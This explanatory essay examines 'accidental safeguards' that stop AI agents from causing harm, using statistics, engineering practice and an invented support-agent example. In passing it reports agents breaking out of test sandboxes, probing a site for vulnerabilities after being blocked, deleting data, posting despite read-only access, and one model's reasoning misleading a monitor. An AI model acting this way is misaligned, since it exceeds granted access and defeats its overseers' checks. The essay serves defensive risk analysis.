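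In most of the cases, people noticed the harm before they noticed the missing safeguard. But some Replit users had seen the danger of a single database months earlier, and Railway's documentation warned that deletions through its API were immediate. Lemkin and Crane still lost their data, at least temporarily.

### What a clean record is worth

When Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July, it found break-ins in six, or about 4.3 per 100,000. If *r* is the rate per run, the chance that *n* runs contain no break-in is

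P(none) = (1 − r)ⁿ

With *r* = 6 ÷ 141,006 and *n* = 10,000, the chance of seeing no break-ins is about 65 percent. An organisation with the same underlying risk would need about 70,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

By the same arithmetic, a clean record rules out only relatively high break-in rates. After 10,000 runs without a break-in, one can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 30 per 100,000, which is seven times the rate Anthropic found. After 100 clean runs, more than many companies try before a launch, that limit is about 3 percent.

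These figures assume that the runs are independent, that each carries the same risk and that reviewers find every break-in, but none of these assumptions is quite true.

Four of the six runs came from one exercise and attacked the same organisation. Repeating that exercise was likely to produce several break-ins, none of which would appear in testing that left it out. Counting three separate incidents instead of six runs halves the rate and raises the chance of seeing no break-ins from 65 to 81 percent. This correction is rough because nobody has published how the 141,006 runs were divided among exercises.

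Missed incidents have a similar effect. If reviewers overlooked half of the break-ins, a record of 10,000 runs would again show none about 81 percent of the time. Anthropic found a seventh run in August among transcripts its first search had missed. Adding it to the six would not make the rate more accurate unless someone also knew how many harmless runs the search had missed.

The assumption of equal risk is the weakest, because a run with a closed internet connection is no evidence of what a model would do with an open one. If only a tenth of the 141,006 runs had an open connection, the rate of harmful runs among them would be ten times higher, and the chance that 10,000 such runs would all be harmless would be only about 1.4 percent. Observing 10,000 harmless runs would then be strong evidence, provided that the connection had been open in every run.

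AISI's test shows how much the conditions can matter. Its agents all had internet access, and they went beyond the exercise in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 percent, which is roughly 1,900 times Anthropic's rate. AISI also counted actions less serious than a break-in, but this difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Few incidents allow even this crude comparison. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) compares 18 incidents involving AI agents from a criminologist's point of view, and finds that only AISI's report gave the number of runs exposed to the danger. The collection includes only incidents that someone noticed and chose to publish, so it can't show how common such incidents are.

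Upgrading the model makes the record of earlier runs even less useful. If the old model gave up after an hour, ten thousand clean runs provide no evidence about what an agent would do in the second hour, and the new model may work on the task for a whole day.

### When one model defeats every barrier

Organisations often rely on several barriers, hoping at least one will hold. If three barriers each fail once in 100 attempts and all three must fail for harm to occur, multiplying the rates gives one harmful attempt in a million. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes layered safeguards to keep AI systems within the law, points out that this multiplication works only if the barriers fail independently.

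Suppose an old model never gets past any of three barriers, while a new model always gets past all of them. A company uses the new model in 1 percent of its runs. Each barrier therefore fails in 1 percent of runs, but all three fail in the same runs, so harm occurs in 1 run in 100. Multiplying the three failure rates, as if they were independent, would give 1 in a million, which understates the risk by a factor of 10,000. Once the company uses the new model for everything, all three barriers fail in every run.

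Accidental safeguards are especially prone to what engineers call common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several barriers that seemed separate. A forgotten file that holds a password, an obscure folder that holds a confidential document and a tedious web form all work mainly by making someone give up, so a more persistent model can get past all three.

So and colleagues compare switching models to a common-cause failure. In their experiment, an automated check accepted three deletions in a row from the four rules about login details, and misuse with the original model rose only from zero to 2.5 percent of runs. Given the same instructions, the weaker model Qwen3-30B misused the login details in 57.5 percent of runs. Two stronger models did so in at most 5 percent.

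In this case the weaker model was the dangerous one, because a written rule works only if the model follows it, and no single rule was enough for Qwen3-30B. Obscurity and tedium, by contrast, protect less well against a stronger model. An organisation that relies on both written rules and these accidental safeguards can therefore lose some protection by switching to either a weaker or a stronger model.

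So and colleagues propose measuring the margin, which is the number of additional safeguards that can fail before harm becomes common (more than 5 percent of runs). In the example, the margin fell from two to one while the rate of misuse barely changed. The margin describes the danger better than past harm does, but it is harder to measure because someone has to deliberately remove safeguards and observe what happens.

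Even the margin holds only for one combination of instructions and model. In another experiment, an automatic optimiser rewrote the text around the safety rules but kept every rule word for word, so an auditor comparing the rules before and after would have found no difference. Two of the optimiser's three final versions still led to misuse with a weaker model.

Designed safeguards can share a cause of failure too. The reasoning Mythos 5 used to justify its attack also misled a monitor that read it. OpenAI's technical report concludes that controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack should overlap but work independently. That is sound advice, but it is hard to confirm that controls are independent until a model exists that can test this.

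### Whether least privilege would have been enough

Security specialists could object that "accidental safeguard" is a new name for an old mistake. Under the rule of least privilege, a program should get no more access than its task needs. They could argue that organisations would never have depended on luck if they had followed this rule.

The rule of granting only necessary access would have prevented a good share of the harm. PocketOS needed a token that could change web addresses, not one that could delete storage. Yue's assistant needed to read her mail but not delete it, and only payroll staff needed the salary list. A narrower role would probably have prevented the disruption at Amazon, and Anthropic's tests didn't need internet access.

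But Crane, Amazon and Anthropic all believed that the access was narrower than it was, so "neglect" is not quite the right word for their cases. They could honestly have said that they were following the rule of least privilege. That rule depends on knowing what access a program really has, and an accidental safeguard can hide a mistake about that for years.

The rule would have helped only partly with OpenAI's package server. The agents needed to download packages but didn't need to leave files, so stricter permissions would have prevented the first message board. But the agents also exploited flaws to gain powers nobody had granted. In the DSEwiki case, OpenAI had tried to follow the rule by giving its agents read-only access, and they posted anyway.

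In other cases, the agent needed the access. Replit's agent had to change an app's database to build the app, and an agent that removes duplicate records must be able to delete records. An assistant has to read its owner's email to answer it, though it may then repeat the contents to somebody else.

*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) explains why ordinary permissions miss this last kind of harm. A permission system checks who is asking and what that account may do, but it usually doesn't consider why the agent wants the information, how sensitive it is or who will receive it next. Fixed rules can block an agent from using an unapproved service, but they can't stop it from sharing too much with an approved one. The paper proposes adding a check on the context of each request, enforced outside the agent.

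Least privilege also does little to limit quantity. Permission to delete one record usually covers others, so the same permission allows 600 deletions or 10,000 unless someone adds a limit. Least privilege would not have saved Ariane 5 either, because its software had no excess access to remove.

The objection is therefore right about many of the remedies but incomplete as an explanation. SharePoint permissions violated least privilege long before Copilot, but little harm followed because finding the exposed files took effort. Copilot reduced that effort, which made the old mistakes urgent. A company with thousands of loose permissions needs to consider both the excess access and the effort of searching when deciding which to fix first.

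### Obstacles that send agents elsewhere

Another objection is that obstacles don't protect anything, because a blocked agent looks for another route. Criminologists call this displacement. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe an agent that tried to download a public dataset from an Australian health agency. Cloudflare, a web security service, blocked the download. Within minutes the agent was probing the agency's site for a vulnerability, and it then fetched the same file from a test server. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, a participant recalled an agent that spent nearly an hour writing scripts to get around a restriction on broadcasting messages.

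The second route can be worse than the first. One agent that Shapira and colleagues studied had no tool for deleting an email, so it wiped its owner's whole mail setup.

Incident reports exaggerate this effect, however, because an agent that stops at an obstacle causes no incident. Lemieux and Abouzeid acknowledge that their collection contains no such cases. OpenAI says its earlier models generally stopped at the limits of their sandbox, and those runs don't appear in incident lists.

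Whether an obstacle helps depends on how often the agent quits and what it does otherwise. Let *h* be the harm the agent would do by the open route, *q* the chance that it gives up when that route is blocked, and *k* the average harm it does if it continues. The obstacle reduces the expected harm if

(1 − q) × k < h

If the agent gives up 90 percent of the time, the obstacle reduces harm unless the alternatives are more than ten times as harmful as the blocked route. If it gives up half the time, alternatives twice as harmful cancel the benefit. If it never gives up, the obstacle increases harm whenever the alternatives are worse on average than the blocked route. An obstacle that reduces harm can therefore start to increase it when the model becomes more persistent.

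The route an agent takes when blocked isn't always worse than the original one. GitHub's restrictions led the agent in AISI's test to use Tor, where AISI's monitoring caught it. Agents are also more likely to stop when they receive a clear refusal, as Opus 4.7 was in Anthropic's replays, but accidental safeguards rarely provide one. An agent that lacks a password can't tell from that alone whether the owner meant to keep it out or forgot to provide the password.

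## How to list accidental safeguards before widening an agent's access

An organisation can look for accidental safeguards before it gives an agent new access or a new model. One procedure has six steps:

1. Name the harms the agent could cause after the change, including by mistake.
2. For each harm, list every condition that prevents or limits it now.
3. Record why each condition exists and who owns it.
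4. Predict what the new access or model will do to each condition.
5. Test the predictions where a failure does no damage.
6. Replace each condition with a designed safeguard, monitor it, or refuse the change.

The procedure combines steps from several sources. Naming harms and reviewing changes in advance are old practices in chemical plants, recording assumptions comes from Leveson's work on accidents, and AI companies already do some of the testing. The cases suggest the remaining step, which is to list conditions that nobody regards as protective and ask why each one exists.

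It helps to start from a possible harm and ask what has prevented it so far, because a list of security controls includes only designed safeguards. For example, asking why the agent hasn't yet emptied the customer database may reveal that the server is too slow to allow it.

### Which protections to count

When process engineers estimate a risk, they count only the safeguards that qualify as independent protection layers. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' glossary entry *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)* defines one as a device, system or action that can stop a chain of events before it causes harm. Neither the event that started the chain nor any other layer may impair it. The entry lists seven attributes, including reliability, regular audits and control over changes.

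*Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals* reduces the criteria to effectiveness, independence and auditability. It observes that people often ignore auditability until someone has to do the audit. An accidental safeguard may be effective and independent, but it isn't auditable because nobody has recorded what it should prevent. Primatech, a consultancy, adds that a safeguard may qualify for one hazard scenario but not another, as with a rate limit set only to stop password guessing.

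Counting accidental safeguards can make a risk look far too small, even if they are independent. Suppose an agent starts a harmful bulk edit ten times a year, and three conditions each stop nine attempts in ten, but only one of them qualifies as a protection layer. Counting all three gives an estimate of one harmful edit a century, while counting only the protection layer gives one a year. The lower estimate may be accurate today, but the higher one is safer for planning.

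### Changes that look like no change

American chemical plants must review most changes before making them. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, introduced this requirement in *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992). The current text, eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, requires a written procedure that covers the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long the change will last, and who must authorise it.

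The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", one that satisfies the design specification. An accidental safeguard could easily disappear through this exemption because it isn't in the specification. A faster server that does everything the old one did doesn't look like a change that needs a safety review, and neither does a new model that scores higher on every test the company runs.

The rule's accompanying guidance counts revisions to computer programs as changes. An organisation that borrows the procedure for agents should therefore treat new models and harnesses as changes. It should do the same for new data, since Replit's agent became dangerous when real records replaced made-up ones.

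The rule also requires the team that analyses a plant's hazards to include an employee with experience of that process. This is useful for agents too, because such an employee is likely to know which obstacles people complain about. The guidance also warns that temporary changes have caused catastrophes and tend to become permanent, so each needs a time limit. Microsoft likewise warns that temporary access for agents becomes permanent in practice if it has no expiry date.

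### Assumptions to watch

A review before a change can't catch conditions that shift by themselves. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, proposes that engineers write down the assumptions a system's safety depends on, then watch for signs, called leading indicators, that an assumption is no longer true. Each indicator needs an assumption, a way and a time to check it, and an action to take if it has failed.

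One of Leveson's examples is TCAS, which warns pilots of a possible collision with another aircraft. Its designers required it to handle two aircraft closing at up to 1,200 knots, because they assumed that commercial aircraft would fly at no more than 600. A faster airliner could make the design unsafe even if TCAS stayed the same. If the assumption is recorded, whoever introduces the airliner can look up what to recheck.

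Leveson uses the word "signpost" for a foreseeable change that should trigger a review, and relies on regular checks to find other changes. For an agent, a new model is a signpost. Nobody plans for real customer data to gradually get into a test database, so finding it takes a regular check, perhaps a weekly search of the database for working email addresses.

For each assumption, Leveson asks only whether it could plausibly fail during the system's life, because estimates of likelihood have often been wrong. Boeing assumed that a battery problem on its 787 would occur once in 10 million flight hours, but it occurred twice in the first 52,000. Leveson's approach suits agents well because few organisations know how often theirs misbehave.

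An indicator can disappear too. Before the 1984 gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, managers turned off the refrigeration for the stored chemical and raised the threshold of the temperature alarm, so it no longer gave an early warning. An engineer who raises the threshold of an agent monitor because it goes off too often may be repeating that mistake.

Leveson says that developers already consider most of these assumptions but fail to document them. They are less likely to have considered accidental safeguards. Nobody at Railway needed to assume that people would prefer a dashboard to an API, so there was no design decision to look up.

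### What a permission makes possible

Stix and colleagues ask whether an agent needs each proposed affordance or permission, and what else each would let it do. Their example is an assistant that summarises and answers email. They drop internet access and permission to delete messages as unnecessary. Archiving also clears an inbox, and archived messages can be recovered.

They then suggest narrowing the remaining access. The assistant could have attached any file on the computer to an email, so they would limit it to one folder that only the user can add files to. It could also have revealed private appointments, so they would give it a calendar that shows only when the user is busy.

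This analysis finds dangers a new permission brings but may miss protections that come from elsewhere. It would probably have led Summer Yue to withhold permission to delete mail, but it gives no reason to ask whether her trial had worked only because the inbox was small. An organisation needs to list both what the change allows and what has been preventing harm so far.

### What AI companies do now

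Since the break-ins of July 2026, Anthropic has asked outside testers to have the model probe its sandbox before a hacking test begins. The model first studies the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, the internet is off, and the exercise ideally takes place inside a second sandbox. Testers should also confirm that the task is solvable in principle, so that a working target, which was an accidental safeguard in those tests, becomes a deliberate one.

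OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to test regularly whether "critical security invariants" hold. An invariant is a property that must always be true, such as "no test agent can reach the internet". OpenAI is also adding automated probes to check that its controls work. Much of this was still in development when it published its plans in August. Regular testing suits accidental safeguards because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change. However, someone must first write the invariant down.

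Microsoft's guidance on agent identity describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role, then grants it more write access than necessary so it can fix the problems it finds. Microsoft recommends a separate identity for each agent, with a named owner and a stated purpose, and separate roles for reading and writing. Extra privileges should expire when a job ends, and a material change to the agent's work should require new approval. Microsoft also wants organisations to list their agents' identities before expanding, but such a list doesn't include protections that come from slow software or scarce data.

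Zabolotnii (2026) proposes a stricter rule in *Trust Is Not a Score*. An agent's authority would change only through a recorded step that passes every mandatory check, and a check with an unknown result would count as a failure. Approval would apply to particular versions of the rules, the context and the software, and would lapse if any of them changed before the agent acted. So permission given to an agent would not carry over when its model was replaced.

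Zabolotnii tested the idea only on synthetic cases. On 72 simulated attempts to act, the new design made the same decisions as a conventional system enforcing the same policy, so there is no evidence yet that it is better. The principle that approval lapses when the model changes is still useful, and an organisation could adopt it without the rest of the scheme.

### A support agent that gets live access

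In an invented example, an online shop is trying out a support agent. The agent reads sample tickets, looks up 500 made-up customers in a test database and drafts replies. The shop now wants it to correct contact details in the live records of 80,000 customers.

The staff name four harms. The agent could change many records wrongly, show one customer's details to another, expose bank details, or help a stranger take over an account by changing its email address. They then list what prevents these harms today:

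| Condition now | What it prevents | Reason and owner | Effect of live access | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers are made up | Disclosure of private details | Easier than copying real data; no owner | Gone | Replace: show only the record of the customer who wrote |
| Login can only read | Wrong edits | Default setting; IT | Gone | Replace: allow edits to four contact fields |
| Only 500 records | Large-scale mistakes | Enough for a trial; no owner | 80,000 records | Replace: allow 20 edits in any 60 minutes |
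| Database resets nightly | Lasting damage | Keeps trials comparable; developers | Gone | Replace: keep old values for 30 days |
| Staff read every draft | Account takeover | To judge the trial; support manager | Too many to read | Replace: a person approves each new email address |
| Staff write the tickets | Malicious requests | Quick to do; no owner | Anyone can write one | Refuse edits unless the customer has logged in |
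| No payment data | Exposure of bank details | Nobody needed it; no owner | Live login shows it | Refuse until IT creates a narrower login |
| Software edits one record at a time | Bulk edits | Old design; supplier | Unchanged | Monitor: try a bulk edit on a copy after each update |

A permissions review would find the read-only login and probably the payment data. It would be less likely to find the other six conditions, because they aren't permissions.

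If the agent can make an edit every two seconds and staff check its work every half hour, the cap reduces the possible wrong edits between checks from 900 to 20. The cap applies to any 60-minute period because a counter that resets on the hour would allow 20 edits just before two o'clock and another 20 just after. The shop expects about 12 genuine edits an hour, so the cap should rarely delay anyone.

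To test the plan, the shop restores a full-size copy of the live database in an isolated environment that can't send email. A small copy might hide a problem, as Yue's trial inbox did. The agent gets the same login it will use later. Staff send it ordinary tickets, a request to change someone else's email address, and a badly worded instruction that could apply to every customer. Afterwards they restore the old values from the record to check that it works.

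An engineer should also send forbidden requests straight to the database with the agent's login, because an agent's refusal to look up bank details shows only what the model did on that occasion. If the database rejects the request, the protection doesn't depend on the model. Running the same kind of test on a volume nobody needed would have exposed the problem with PocketOS's token.

### The same permissions with a new model

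Six months later, the shop wants to replace the model with a more capable one. The login, the limits and the data stay the same, so a review of permissions finds nothing to discuss. The staff go through the harms again, and this time they ask which protections depend on how the old model behaves:

| Situation | Old model | Prediction for the new model | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague has locked a customer's delivery address | Reports the lock and stops | May put the new address in the billing field | Replace: lock all four fields together |
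| Old tickets contain staff passwords | Never searches them | May find a password and use it | Replace: delete the passwords and issue new ones |
| A customer gives an unclear address | Asks what the customer meant | May guess from earlier orders | Replace: the customer confirms every new address |
| A complaint about money runs to many messages | Loses track and passes it to a person | May settle it alone | Replace: send all such complaints to a person |
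| The agent reaches 20 edits in an hour | Rarely happens | May happen daily, so staff ask for a higher cap | Keep the cap and review any increase as a new change |
| The system stores old values for 30 days | Never touches them | May find a way to alter them | Monitor: test whether its login can reach them |

Some of these protections come from the old model's faults, so people are unlikely to list them as safeguards. For example, the old model loses track of long complaints, which ensures that a person handles the shop's most difficult customers. The new model is better at the job, so the shop could lose that human attention.

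The predictions may be wrong, so the shop runs both models on the same tickets. Some tickets should be impossible to complete, to show how persistent each model is when it gets stuck. Each run needs as much time as the agent will have in normal use, or the test may end before the new model starts trying other ways to complete the ticket.

The shop would also have to run this test on about 150 locked records to have a 95 percent chance of catching a model that works around 2 percent of locks.

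Refusing a new model is harder than refusing a new permission, because a supplier may eventually withdraw the old version of a rented model and force the shop to switch. The shop can then narrow the agent's access during the change, for example by having the new model only draft edits for the first few weeks.

### Cost and tired reviewers

Leveson's experience suggests that the lists are long but manageable. She found 250 potential risks when she applied an early version of the method to a new safety authority at NASA. Design changes or contingency plans could deal with most of them without constant checking, and the Space Shuttle programme was already collecting 600 measurements a month. Other researchers used a related method at a water treatment plant and found 43 warning signs, 37 of them new to the staff. The plant added 14 to its safety system.

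Agents may be harder to review because they change so quickly. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged faults such as broken tasks in more than 10 percent of the environments in use. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training too long.

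Slow reviews are also dangerous because people start to work around them. Leveson suggests treating the time an approval takes as a leading indicator. If approvals keep taking longer, someone should find out why before engineers begin to skip reviews.

The amount of review should therefore depend on the change. Under the American guidance for chemical plants, a checklist and one authorised reviewer may be enough for a small, well-understood change, while a significant change may need a full hazard evaluation. For an agent, the shorter check might be enough for a change to the wording of its replies, but a first login to a live system needs the full procedure.

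Approval requests should also be limited while the agent is working. Stix and colleagues warn that asking users to grant extra permissions can make a system less safe if they don't consider what they are accepting, and Claude Code's users paid less attention as requests added up. At 12 edits an hour, the invented shop's agent would make 96 requests in an eight-hour day if every edit needed approval. If one edit in 12 changes an email address, requiring approval only for those edits would leave eight requests, few enough for someone to compare each with the customer's message.

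The shop also has to decide what happens when the reviewer is ill. Zabolotnii would have the agent wait or stop if nobody qualified can respond in time, and never treat silence as approval. Customers then wait longer for a correction, but the delay is worth accepting for a change of email address, because a wrong address could give someone else control of the whole account.

### Conditions that nobody lists

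Any list of accidental safeguards will be incomplete, as Zabolotnii's experiments illustrate on a small scale. An AI model from another company wrote 79 test violations without seeing the checks they would face, and 35 got through. Some of these fell outside what the checks were meant to cover or resulted from faults in the test. Without them, 16 of 62 still got through. A stricter rule for combining the checks didn't help, because none of the checks tested for those violations.

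Teams can find more safeguards by asking people who use the system every day what slows them down, since each complaint may point to a protection. They can also ask what stopped past near misses from becoming worse. On a copy of the system, engineers can remove one condition at a time and see whether the agent starts to cause harm. If an incident occurs, Leveson recommends asking why the list didn't predict it, because the answer may reveal other gaps.

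Some designed safeguards work even against causes that nobody thought of. The shop's cap limits wrong edits, and its record of old values lets staff reverse them, whether the edits come from a misunderstanding, a malicious ticket or a fault in the harness. Neither safeguard helps with disclosures, which nobody can undo, so for those the shop should focus mainly on keeping the agent from seeing data it doesn't need.

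The list also needs protection, because it describes the organisation's weak points and what keeps each one safe. A thief would find it valuable, and an agent searching shared files for a way past an obstacle could come across it. It is best stored somewhere the agent's login can't access.

Nobody has shown that this procedure prevents incidents. Leveson, Stix and colleagues, and Zabolotnii report no study of whether such inventories prevent them, and neither do the plans and guidance from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Leveson says the evidence that the method is practical is anecdotal and calls for more careful evaluation. At the water plant, a structured search found warning signs that experienced staff had not been using, but the results don't show that the plant became safer.

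A company with many agents could produce better evidence on whether the inventory is worth the extra time. It could choose at random which planned changes get an inventory and which get only the usual permission review, test every change on a copy of the live system before release, and count the harmful actions that each review failed to predict. Serious incidents are too rare to compare directly, but failures in these tests should be common enough.
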